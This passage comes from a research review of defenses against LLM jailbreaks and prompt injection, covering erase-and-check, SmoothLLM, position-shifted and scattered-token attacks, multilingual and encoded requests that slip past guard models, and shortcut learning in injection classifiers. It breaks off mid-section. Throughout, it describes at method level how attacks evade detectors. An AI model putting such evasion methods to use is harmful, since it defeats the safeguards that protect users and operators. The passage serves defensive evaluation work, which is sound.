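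The certificate also doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter misses when no attack text is added. Llama 2 fails to recognize 8% of AdvBench requests as harmful. Erase-and-check may flag a shortened version of one of these by luck, but it doesn't guarantee that it will. AdvBench's requests are blunt, so the detection rate could be lower than 92% on requests that need more judgment.

Kumar and colleagues also offer faster versions that don't provide the certificate. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and detected more than 90% of machine-made suffix attacks. Another repeatedly erases whichever token most increases the filter's harmfulness score, and it detected more than 94% after nine rounds. This second version works without information about where the added text is, but it was tested only on suffixes, which the search program had optimized against the filter rather than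 the complete defense.

### SmoothLLM and fragile suffixes

SmoothLLM is designed to damage the attack rather than recover the request, which is the aim of erase-and-check. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that machine-made suffixes often stop working after small changes to their spelling. Without the defense, the attacks succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2. Some kinds of random change to 10% of the suffix's characters reduced the success rate to below 1%.

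The defense uses this fragility in three steps:

1. It makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each.
2. The model answers every copy, and a checker decides which answers contain forbidden material.
3. The defense takes a majority vote and returns one of the answers that agree with the result.

The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, so the procedure can be applied without knowing where the attack is. The proof, however, covers only a request followed by a suffix. It also assumes the suffix is *k*-unstable, meaning the attack fails if at least *k* of the suffix's characters differ from the original and succeeds otherwise.

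Let *a* be the probability that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. With *N* copies, the probability that the defense returns a harmless answer is

Σ C(*N*, *t*) · *aᵗ* · (1 − *a*)^(*N* − *t*)

where the sum runs over every *t* from half of *N*, rounded up, to *N*, and C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. The value of *a* depends on how many changes are likely to land in the suffix. The average Llama 2 prompt in the experiments had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. If the defense changes 5% of the characters, that makes 8 changes, of which about 4.5 hit the suffix on average. With ten copies, the formula gives:

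| Changes needed to break the suffix (*k*) | One copy is harmless | The defense succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 62% |
| 8 | Under 1% | Almost 0% |

Only the attack differs between rows. Changing 10% of the characters would raise the defense's success rate in the last row to about 99%, but an attack with a higher *k* would lower it. Voting also lowers the defense's odds when most copies fail to break the attack. If each copy is harmless 30% of the time, a vote among ten copies gives a harmless result only 15% of the time.

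Erase-and-check's proof holds for any suffix of the right length, however the attacker found it. SmoothLLM's proof needs a value of *k*, which Robey and colleagues could estimate only from existing attacks. They call the condition a simplifying assumption and use the formula mainly to choose settings. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) loosens the condition by allowing a small share of sufficiently altered copies to jailbreak the model. In the example with *k* at 8 and 10% of characters changed, letting a tenth of those copies succeed would lower the defense's success rate from about 99% to 95%. This is more realistic, but a defender still has to estimate *k* from known attacks, and now the extra share as well.

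### How SmoothLLM performed

SmoothLLM cut the success rate of Zou and colleagues' attack to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2 when it used more than six copies of the prompt and replaced characters at random. It was less effective against PAIR, which uses another language model to write fluent jailbreaks. PAIR's success rate fell by only about half on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. A fluent jailbreak works through its meaning, which a model can often still understand when a few characters are wrong.

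Those errors also affect honest users. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies that each had 5% of their characters changed. Robey and colleagues reduced this loss by using the copies only for the vote, then answering the original prompt if the vote found no jailbreak. This version performed as well as the undefended model on a test of instruction following. The model must still answer every copy, which multiplies the computation.

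Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. The search program couldn't work directly on SmoothLLM because random changes and a vote don't provide the smooth signal it follows. So they built a substitute that blends altered versions inside the model, ran the search on that, and tried the resulting attacks on the real defense. These attacks were no stronger than ordinary ones. That is weak evidence of robustness, since the substitute may have differed too much from SmoothLLM for the attacks to carry over.

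Later evidence is less favorable. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that scattered tokens got past SmoothLLM and erase-and-check far more often than suffixes did, though a perplexity filter still stopped them all. Their search continued when a defense blocked an attempt, so the test was closer to adaptive than static.

The result doesn't contradict erase-and-check's proof, because suffix mode doesn't cover scattered tokens and infusion mode covers only as many as the defender can feasibly erase. Kumar and colleagues knew of no example of this attack in 2023, but one now exists, so the assumption of a single block no longer describes what attackers can do. The perplexity filter succeeded because these tokens were still gibberish.

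### When the block moves

Attackers can also move their text without splitting it. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) optimized blocks of tokens for either the start or the end of a request, using 100 AdvBench requests and five open models with about seven billion parameters each. They first measured how often each block worked in the position it was optimized for, then tried it in both positions and counted the attack as successful if either attempt worked.

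| Model | Made for the start: start only | Made for the start: either place | Made for the end: end only | Made for the end: either place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama 2 | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

The best place for an attack depended on the model. On Qwen, blocks made for the start worked on 60 requests and blocks made for the end worked on 45, so a test that used only suffixes would have made Qwen look safer than it was. On Mistral, the end was clearly better.

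Moving a finished block helped much less consistently. It raised the success rate from 83% to 99% on Vicuna and from 71% to 80% on Mistral for blocks made for the start, but six of the ten comparisons changed by one percentage point or less. Counting a success in either place gives the attacker two attempts instead of one. The experiment did not test two attempts in the same place, so some of the increase may come from the extra attempt.

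The increases were larger when Eddoubi and colleagues tested blocks on models other than the one that produced them. Suffixes made on Llama 2 worked on 24% of requests to Vicuna when placed at the end, and on 73% when success in either position counted. An attacker who can't inspect the target model has to rely on this kind of transfer, so a defender who tests only one position could badly underestimate the risk.

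These experiments challenge the assumption that attack text sits in a fixed place, but not that it forms a single block. The suffix certificate doesn't cover a block at the start of a request, but the insertion certificate does if the block is short enough. An erase-and-check user could therefore respond to these attacks by running 810 checks instead of 20 on a 50-token input.

### A suffix defense tested in other positions

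In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (July 2026), He, Lin and colleagues presented a defense for classifiers built on language models, such as content filters. It too concentrates on the end of the input, but they also tested it against attacks placed elsewhere.

Inside a language model, each token has a list of numbers that the model updates layer by layer. He et al. train a small module to correct these numbers for the last tokens of the input, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. During training, they disturb the numbers in whatever way would most increase the classifier's error, and the module learns to counteract these changes.

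The module has to cover a window of tokens because information from earlier tokens flows into later ones. In a test with Pythia-1.4B, a small model trained to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, a machine-made attack succeeded 61% of the time when only the last token was corrected and 26% of the time when the last 20 were.

They then placed the attacker's ten tokens in three different positions:

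| Position of the added tokens | Success rate without the defense | Success rate with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| End | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| Middle | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Start | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The defense prevented almost three quarters of the successful attacks when the attack text was at the end, about two fifths when it was in the middle, and hardly any when it was at the start. The difference at the start amounts to about two of the 100 reviews in the test. Reporting only the first row would have made the defense look equally useful everywhere. The three rows also show that the defense shifts the attacker's best position from the end to the middle, where attacks still succeed 34% of the time.

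"Middle" here means 90% of the way through the review. In a 400-token review, about 40 tokens of ordinary text would follow the attack, so the attack would be just outside the protected window. He and colleagues did not report a test with the attack halfway through the review, where the window might help less.

The weak result for attacks at the start may also be specific to this kind of classifier, which bases its verdict on the last token, so text at the start affects it only indirectly. The chat models Eddoubi and colleagues tested were often vulnerable to text at the start, and one was more vulnerable there than at the end. A defender can't assume the same positions are safe in both kinds of system.

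He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who know where the protected window is. They also kept the ten attack tokens in one block at every position they tested.

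## Defenses that expect one language and ordinary spelling, from 2023

An attacker can change the language or characters of a payload without changing its meaning or position. This gets past a defense if the detector can't interpret the new version but the model can. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) describes this problem for encoded text, where safety filters often fail to interpret requests that the model behind them understands.

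The problem arises because the detector and the model it protects differ in what text they can understand. A detector has to check every input quickly, so developers usually make it far smaller than the model, and they often train it mostly on English. The larger model has learned dozens of languages and can often decode simply encoded text.

The two may also split text into tokens differently, and a classifier that learned a word as one token may not recognize it when it is split into several. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), random text that was 20 tokens long for DeBERTa, a small model on which developers build many detectors, was about 35 tokens long for Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. The gap may be smaller for natural text.

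### Translated requests in 2023

In 2023, translating a forbidden request was often enough to get an answer. Shan and Yang (2025), in *SEALGuard*, recount two studies from that year. In one, translated requests drew unsafe answers from GPT-4 79% of the time. In the other, they succeeded 81% of the time on ChatGPT and 41% on GPT-4. Protection was weakest in low-resource languages, which have little text online for models to learn from. The common explanation was that developers had done most safety training in English, so models had learned to understand other languages better than to refuse in them.

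Research from the same period found that models could also follow requests written in ciphers and other encodings. Zychlinski and Kainan cite results in which encoded or altered text evaded prominent guardrails up to 100% of the time.

### Translation alone now mostly fails

*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) repeated the translation test in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu on seven commercial models from 2024 and early 2025. It kept only the 47 requests whose machine translations scored well when translated back into English. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers to more than 10% of them, 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. In 2023, GPT-3.5 had given harmful answers to 83.49% of Kiswahili requests from the same collection.

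Conversations of several turns were much more successful. Marx and Dunaiski took 55 conversations that people had already used to jailbreak models, translated them automatically and sent them to all seven models. They then asked native speakers to correct the opening message and carry on the conversation themselves with three of the models. These are the shares of conversations that produced harmful content:

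| Language | Automatic translation | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| English (no translation) | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

The overall averages were 59.8% and 75.8% in the paper's results section, but 59.5% and 77.08% in its conclusion. These averages include English, which had the highest rate with automatic translation and nearly the highest with human testers. The attacks therefore succeeded mainly because of the conversation format, and most translations made them less effective.

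Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor, because human testers did better than machine translation. But the rate also rose by 15 points in English, where nothing was translated. The human testers could adapt to the model's replies, which a fixed script can't do, and they didn't test Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant of the seven models.

### Some models are weaker in English

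Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested single requests on a much larger scale. They sent 315 requests in ten languages to 61 model configurations, ten times each, and collected 1.9 million responses. A configuration is a model with particular settings for how randomly it chooses words, so one model can have several configurations.

Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. The Grok configurations gave unsafe answers to an average of 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models followed the older pattern and were often weakest in Swahili or Javanese.

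A model might look safer in Bengali because it didn't understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok and found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of responses. After correcting for these, Grok still did six to nine percentage points worse in English than in the low-resource languages. On a second collection of requests, 22 of 53 configurations were again weakest in English, but this time they included eight GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations than before. Which models are weakest in English therefore depends partly on the requests and languages in the test.

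Low-resource languages can still weaken a model's protection against particular requests. To find these cases, Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model that separates a language's general effect from its effect on one request:

P(safe) = σ( *α* [ (*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*) ] )

The term *θ* is the model's general safety, and *δ* is how much that safety changes in the given language. *β* is how hard the request is to handle safely in English, *γ* is the general difficulty of the language, and *τ* is the extra difficulty of this request in this language. The factor *α* is how well the request distinguishes safer models from less safe ones, and σ turns the result into a probability. For example, if *α* is 1 and the difference in brackets is 2, the chance of a safe response is 88%. Raising *τ* by 1 lowers it to 73% if nothing else changes.

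*τ* was larger than the language's general effect for 44% of the requests examined in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. A model can therefore fail less often overall in a language and still have more trouble with particular requests in it.

Marx and Dunaiski found the lowest single-request failure rates in English, even for DeepSeek, which Zhang and colleagues found weakest in English. This conflict is mild because the smaller study had too few requests to establish language differences within individual models. Both teams found that translating a request no longer reliably defeats the models' own safeguards, but neither study shows whether a separate detector in front of a model would recognize the translation.

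### Separate guard models still have language gaps

Shan and Yang tested guards on harmful requests in English and machine translations into nine Southeast Asian languages. They also tested jailbreak prompts in all ten languages. The figures are the shares each guard caught:

| Guard | English requests | Translated requests | Jailbreaks in ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 58.78% | 49.63% | 41.02% |
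| OpenAI Moderation | 59.74% | 29.4% | 21.91% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 45% | 45% | 45% |

Language explains only part of the larger Llama Guard's drop from 58.78% to 41.02%. The jailbreaks also used different wording and came from other collections of requests, and some were in English. Translation alone caused a drop of about nine points for this guard and 30 for OpenAI Moderation. The smaller Llama Guard had no gap between English and the other languages, but it missed more than half the requests in every language.

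Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, found larger losses in ten African languages. Their guards had to decide whether an assistant's replies in a conversation broke a written safety policy. This is a broader task than checking an input, but it still shows how well the guards understand the languages. These are the F1 scores, out of 100:

| Guard | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in an African language |
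|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard | 36.94 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.22 | 44.50 | 37.61 |
| PolyGuard | 58.31 | 60.53 | 60.90 |
| CultureGuard | 86.76 | 69.91 | 67.00 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.26 | 84.85 | 78.27 |

The language of the policy matters as well as the language of the conversation. Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard both lost about seven more points when the policy was also in an African language. An operator who translates a policy for local use could therefore make the guard less accurate.

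PolyGuard scored no lower in other languages than in English, but gpt-oss-safeguard was still more accurate in every setting.

### Mixing languages

Testing a guard separately in English, French and German leaves out sentences that combine them. Many multilingual people switch languages mid-sentence, so a defender can't treat mixing as suspicious in itself.

In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) tested nine audio models with spoken requests in five European languages. The average jailbreak success rate was 16.39% for speech in a single language. It rose only slightly, to 17.01%, when English was mixed with another language, but reached 20.92% when both languages were non-English.

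The increase for two non-English languages appeared in all nine models except SALMoNN, whose rate fell from 24.80% to 10.67%. Poor comprehension doesn't explain the overall pattern, because several of the most vulnerable models did well on comprehension tests. The experiment measured the audio models' own refusals, so it doesn't show how a separate text detector would handle mixed languages.

### Normalizing unusual characters

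Altered characters can get an attack past a detector, just as an unfamiliar language can, when the model can recover words that the detector can't. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) found in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* that such changes evaded six guardrails, with up to 100% success.

Defenders often respond with normalization, which converts different versions of a character into one standard form. The Unicode standard, which assigns numbers to characters, can represent some characters in more than one way. An accented letter, for instance, can be one character or a plain letter followed by an accent. The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* recommends NFC, a mild form that makes these representations consistent, for general text. A stronger form, NFKC, also removes differences of style and loses information. For example, it turns x² into x2,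 which changes the meaning of a formula. NFKC therefore suits identifiers such as account names better than ordinary writing.

Neither form merges letters from different alphabets that look alike. *Stringalign* (2026) explains that software needs separate lists for those. The detector of AI-written text in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) uses such a list and also removes accents and invisible formatting characters. This cleaning could badly damage text in other languages. Vietnamese uses accents to distinguish words. Many ordinary Russian letters look like Latin ones, so a replacement list could corrupt genuine Russian text.

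*DeBERTa-ConPara* reports that normalizing text helps when the detector is in use, but that normalizing the training data removes the altered examples the detector should learn from. The final version therefore trains on raw text and normalizes only new inputs.

A defender must also decide whether to send the normalized text only to the detector or to the model as well. If only the detector gets it, the model keeps the user's exact words, but the two programs are again reading different texts. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) warns that a filter working on normalized text may miss content that affects the model. If both get the normalized text, they read the same thing, but the model loses any formulas, accents or code details that normalization removed.

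### Removing characters and correcting spelling

Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, warns that deleting every zero-width character can break Indic scripts and emoji, which use some of these invisible characters to join visible symbols. Graves recommends removing only specific suspicious patterns. This preserves more legitimate text, but the filter then covers only the patterns its designer knows about.

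Technical writing raises a similar problem with control tokens, which mark where each message in a conversation begins and ends. Software can convert text in a user's message into one of these tokens. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) tested 16,415 altered versions of such text and found that, without a defense, 27.3% still produced a real control token. Filters that deleted the text stopped every version, but they would also delete it from a programmer's legitimate question about chat formats. The paper's method changes the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so that no message text can become a control token. This stopped every version without deleting anything.

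Correcting spelling is less promising. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), automatic correction restored 67% of corrupted words, but it didn't significantly improve accuracy in any of eight combinations of model and task, and it reduced accuracy in one. The tests used reasoning and reading questions, not attacks, but the results show that fixing most of the words may not restore what a model needs to understand a text.

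Treating misspellings as suspicious would also penalize people who have no spell checker for their language. *KinyaMed* (2026) points out that variation in the text is normal when patients type medical questions on phones in a low-resource language.

### Counting characters per token

Zychlinski and Kainan try to detect encoded text without decoding it. Tokenizers give common strings their own tokens and build rare strings from short pieces, so encoded text needs more tokens than ordinary text of the same length. Their filter divides the number of characters by the number of tokens and flags the text if the result is too low.

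In one example, 613 characters of English became 128 tokens (4.8 characters per token), while an encoded version of the same length became 294 tokens (2.1 per token). With a threshold between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, depending on the tokenizer, the filter was at least 99.7% accurate on about 120,000 prompts, all of them English or encoded English. It needs only about three tokens, so it can also check a long input piece by piece.

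The filter was much worse at telling encoded text from ordinary Chinese and Arabic. Zychlinski and Kainan added GPT-2's tokenizer to recognize these writing systems and exempt them from the English threshold. They didn't test encoded versions of Chinese or Arabic. Their fix also depends on the writing system, so it might not help a language like isiZulu, which uses Latin letters but may break into short tokens because it is rare in training data. Harmless technical material such as encryption keys could set off the filter for the same reason.

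A defender can decode text before checking it, but has to know which encodings to expect. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes a scanner for AI shopping agents that recognized look-alike letters, invisible characters and instructions in several languages, but missed two standard encodings. The paper proposes adding a decoding step for each. In a small test on harmless text, the scanner's false alarms came mainly from Hebrew policy text, code blocks and numbered tutorials.

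### Training detectors in more languages

Shan and Yang built their own guard, SEALGuard, from a model already trained on Southeast Asian languages. That training alone wasn't enough, since the model caught only 15% of harmful prompts. After further training on 14,800 labeled prompts, it caught 97%. Its published detection rate and precision imply a false positive rate of about 0.6%. But the test prompts came from the same collections and translation service as the training prompts, so accuracy could be lower on messages that native speakers write.

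Multilingual training can also shift errors from one group of users to another. Abdullahi and colleagues found that PolyGuard and CultureGuard missed violations most often in English, and suggest that multilingual training may have weakened their English coverage. CultureGuard missed fewer violations in African languages, but its F1 score there was lower, which implies that a larger share of its alarms were false. Speakers of those languages would therefore face more unnecessary blocking.

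Covering more languages can also require a larger, slower model. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* compares two detectors for jailbreaks and injections, one built on a multilingual model and the other on a smaller model without multilingual training. The larger one had an AUC of 0.998 in English and 0.995 in a multilingual test. The smaller one scored 0.995 and 0.942, but took 19 milliseconds per check instead of 92. Meta tested both in eight languages but reports detection rates at a 1% false positive rate only for English, so the practical gap in other languages is unclear.

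Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a guide for developers, suggests the smaller detector for applications that have limited resources and handle only English text. The guide states the language assumption openly, but a developer can easily misjudge whether it holds. An assistant for English speakers may still open a web page or email in another language, and an attacker can choose that language. The risk depends on which languages the model understands, not which ones its users speak. The developer could block every language except English, but then the assistant couldn't read harmless text in those languages.

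### Matching the detector to the model

A detector with the same tokenizer and language knowledge as the protected model would leave fewer gaps to exploit. The simplest way to get one is to use a large general model as the guard. In Abdullahi and colleagues' test with both texts in African languages, the best score, 80.59, came from DeepSeek-3.1, a general model with 671 billion parameters. That was still well below its 98.42 in English, and running a model that size on every email or web page would cost far more than running a small classifier.

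Matching also removes a possible benefit of using different tokenizers. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* describes a system that runs two classifiers and treats disagreement between their scores as a warning. The system detected attacks designed against only one of the classifiers. The paper suggests, but does not test, that splitting text in different ways makes it harder for such an attack to work on both. A defender could keep that advantage by using two detectors with different tokenizers, as long as both handle the languages the model does.

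## Trained classifiers that expect familiar wording and settings, from 2024

Many of the detectors that miss attacks in unfamiliar languages are small classifiers trained on labeled examples. Besides language, a classifier can come to rely on words that attackers often use, or on whether an attack arrives as its own message or inside a longer document.

### How developers train a small classifier

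The security company Protect AI and Meta both build detectors on versions of Microsoft's DeBERTa, which have already learned general patterns in text. Turning such a model into a detector takes four steps:

1. The developers collect texts and label each one as harmless or as an attack.
2. They add a final layer that gives each text two scores, one per label, and convert the scores into probabilities.
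3. For each text they compute the loss, which is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct label. An attack that the model rates as 90% likely to be an attack adds a loss of 0.11, and one that it rates as 10% likely adds 2.3.
4. A training program adjusts the model to reduce the loss and repeats this over the whole collection.

Any feature that separates attack examples from benign ones will reduce a classifier's training loss, even if the feature has nothing to do with what the writer wants.

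Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes the detector usually called ProtectAI v2. Protect AI trained it on data from 22 public datasets, plus injections that the company wrote using research papers, security competitions and user feedback. The company reports 99.93% accuracy on its evaluation set and 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not used in training. It also says the detector handles only English and does not detect jailbreaks.

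Outsiders can't fully check which kinds of attack the training data contains. When the user timesler asked about this in *Details of training dataset(s)*, a developer replied that the company balances transparency with confidentiality.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) introduced Meta's first Prompt Guard, a classifier for detecting both jailbreaks and instructions planted in third-party material. For its successor, Prompt Guard 2, Meta dropped the separate injection label as "too broad to be useful". The new detector is meant to flag only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions.

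Meta also added a loss penalty that keeps the model from becoming too certain about harmless training examples. In Meta's private test on English jailbreaks, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate rose from 21.2% to 97.5%. Meta attributes the improvement to the model now reliably giving its highest scores to prompts that resemble known attacks. This scoring helps only if new attacks also resemble known ones.

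### Shortcut features

A shortcut feature separates attacks from harmless text in the training data but not in general. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 attacks, 900 of which contain the word "ignore", and 1,000 harmless prompts, 10 of which contain it. A classifier that flagged only the texts containing that word would be 94.5% accurate. It would be about as accurate on a test set drawn from the same collection, so testing would not reveal the problem. But it would flag a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning, and it would miss any attack that avoids the word.

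Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, describe the condition for this in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If *φ*(*x*) is a surface feature of a prompt *x* and *z* is its label, they expect a shortcut when

I(*φ*(*x*); *z*) ≫ I(intent of *x*; *z*)

Taken literally, this can't happen when the labels correctly reflect intent, because nothing can then predict the label better than intent does. But a classifier can still learn to rely on a word that predicts the label nearly as well as intent does and is much easier to recognize.

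Trained defenses can also rely on where text appears in the prompt. Li and colleagues gave models two harmless exam questions in one prompt. An undefended Llama 3 refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. After training to resist injections with a method called StruQ, it refused 6% of the first and 90% of the second. StruQ changes the protected model instead of adding a separate detector, but it also relies on example attacks, many of which come late in the prompt.

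### NotInject and harmless uses of attack vocabulary

PIGuard, which caught most BIPIA attacks but few AgentDojo ones, came out of an attempt to remove the vocabulary shortcut. Li and Liu first presented this work in *InjecGuard* (2024), and Li, Liu and colleagues published it under the detector's current name in *PIGuard* (2025).

To measure the problem, Li and Liu built NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, and picked out those that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed words that had no real connection to attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts, 113 with one of the remaining words, 113 with two and 113 with three. The researchers checked that the prompts were safe.

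| Detector | NotInject prompts passed | Ordinary harmless prompts passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

The first Prompt Guard let through only three of the 339 prompts. Li and Liu describe ProtectAI v2's 56.6% as close to random guessing, but a detector that flagged nothing would score 100% on these prompts because none of them are attacks. Llama Guard 3 flags almost nothing, so the first column is hard to interpret without the last.

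The low scores could have come from something unusual about the prompts other than their vocabulary, so Li, Yu and colleagues removed the trigger words from the 113 prompts that had three. The share that ProtectAI v2 flagged fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, and Prompt Guard 2's share fell from 11.5% to 1.7%. The words therefore caused most of these two detectors' false alarms on these prompts. A detector from the company deepset still flagged 86.7%, down from 87.6%, so it must have been reacting to something else.

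### How PIGuard removes the shortcut

Li and Liu trained a classifier in the usual way, then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't contain an injection, so any token the classifier flagged by itself was a sign that it had learned a shortcut. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts using combinations of the flagged tokens, added these to the training data, and retrained the classifier from scratch.

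They measured the effect of each addition separately:

| Training data | NotInject prompts passed | Ordinary harmless prompts passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 public datasets | 75.2% | 78.5% | 70.2% |
| The same, plus 435 generated attacks in 17 formats | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| The same, plus 1,000 harmless prompts with flagged tokens | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

The 435 generated attacks covered formats that were rare in the public data, such as spreadsheets and log files. They made up less than 3% of the attacks in the final training set, but they raised the detection rate by almost six points. They also raised the share of harmless NotInject prompts that the classifier wrongly flagged by 11 points. Adding harmless prompts reversed that increase without lowering the detection rate.

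The improvement on NotInject may come partly from how Li and Liu made the data. They didn't train on NotInject itself, but GPT-4o-mini wrote the harmless prompts for both NotInject and the training set from the same instructions, with one, two or three suspicious words in each. PIGuard could have learned what GPT-4o-mini's harmless prompts look like as well as how people use these words. The last column also includes attacks from BIPIA, which supplied some of PIGuard's training data.

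### The same instruction alone and inside a document

NotInject tests whether familiar vocabulary causes false alarms. Unfamiliar wording or settings can also make a detector miss an attack, and *Confidently Wrong* examined both in one experiment.

The experiment used two kinds of injected instruction from BIPIA. Some asked for harmful content, such as scams. Others were worded harmlessly but would still take over the task, for instance by making the model answer in another language. Each detector scored both kinds by themselves and inside documents such as emails. The scores are the average probability of an attack:

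| Detector | Wording | By itself | Inside a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | Harmless | 0.523 | 0.070 |
| ProtectAI v2 | Harmful | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Harmless | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Harmful | 0.105 | 0.072 |

ProtectAI v2's score for the harmlessly worded instructions fell to about a seventh of its former value when they were placed inside documents. A detector that recognized indirect injections would score them higher there.

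*Confidently Wrong* concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content rather than to the presence of a planted instruction. That fits Prompt Guard 2, which scored harmful wording higher in both settings. It fits ProtectAI v2 less well, because that detector scored harmlessly worded standalone instructions more than twice as high as harmful ones. ProtectAI v2 seems to recognize some commands when they stand alone but miss them in a document.

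Meta's definition makes Prompt Guard 2's score of 0.005 less surprising. A line asking for an answer in another language doesn't explicitly override anything, so it arguably isn't something the detector should flag. But Meta also says the detector catches prompt injections, and a developer who reads only that could expect it to catch such a line.

### What the padding control rules out

Input length alone doesn't explain why ProtectAI v2's scores dropped when the instructions were placed in documents. *Confidently Wrong* surrounded the same harmlessly worded instructions with up to 600 characters of either an ordinary document or neutral padding. At 600 characters, the average score was 0.007 in the document and 0.600 in the padding. The detector also didn't cut the instructions off, since the longest input in the main test had 206 tokens and the detector reads up to 512.

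The paper attributes the drop to the coherence of the surrounding text. The control doesn't quite establish that, because the documents may also differ from the padding in how closely they resemble harmless training examples, which would lower the score of anything inside them. Neutral padding may also look odd enough to raise the score. Either way, the detector scores the input as a whole, and an attacker who plants an instruction in a real email gets an ordinary-looking input without extra work.

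### How often the detectors missed these instructions

The averages don't show how many attacks get through, which depends on the threshold. *Confidently Wrong* set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless standalone prompts. At those thresholds, ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2 (86M) each missed 69% of the harmlessly worded instructions in documents, and they flagged 40% and 14.5% of the harmless documents, respectively. With thresholds raised to flag only 1% of those documents, they missed 99% and 96% of the instructions.

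Some of the injections that ProtectAI v2 missed would have worked. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, followed 38% of them and 46% of those the classifier caught. That difference is too small to be meaningful with this many attacks.

ProtectAI v2 did much better on a public collection of jailbreaks, catching 86% of them, even though Protect AI says the classifier doesn't detect jailbreaks. Protect AI lists the same collection among its data sources, which may explain the result.

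All the documents and planted instructions came from BIPIA, and each instruction was at the end of its document. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the detectors would score an instruction in the middle of a long web page.

### A dataset where position gives nothing away

Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, tried to remove the position and vocabulary shortcuts when building the data. The dataset, from November 2026, has 5,441 prompts in 16 categories. Most of them imitate an application that gives the model a task, such as summarizing or translating, followed by a document in quotation marks. Each of these prompts also contains one added instruction, which may be harmless or malicious and may sit inside the quoted document or after it:

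| Place of the instruction | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the quoted text | 1,010 | 858 |
| After the quoted text | 707 | 858 |

A harmless instruction inside the document might ask a colleague to correct a due date, while one after the document might ask the model to keep its reply brief. A rule that labels every instruction inside the quotation marks malicious and every other one harmless would be right 54.4% of the time, so position alone is almost useless. Akhi also used typical attack verbs in harmless instructions and included questions about topics like ignoring spaces in program code.

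The remaining prompts include attacks that are not embedded in a document. Some use encoded text, and others split an instruction between two parts of the same prompt.

Akhi trained a DeBERTa classifier on this data. It scored 100% on a random tenth of the training pool held back for testing, but 70% of those test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt, and every type of attack in the test also appeared in training. When Akhi used encoded, divided and non-English attacks only in the test, accuracy fell to an average of 75.5% over three training runs. Labeling every prompt an attack would have scored 66.0%.

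### Why ProtectAI v2 scored higher

ProtectAI v2 scored 93.6% on the second test without any training on Akhi's data. The two detectors had very different strengths:

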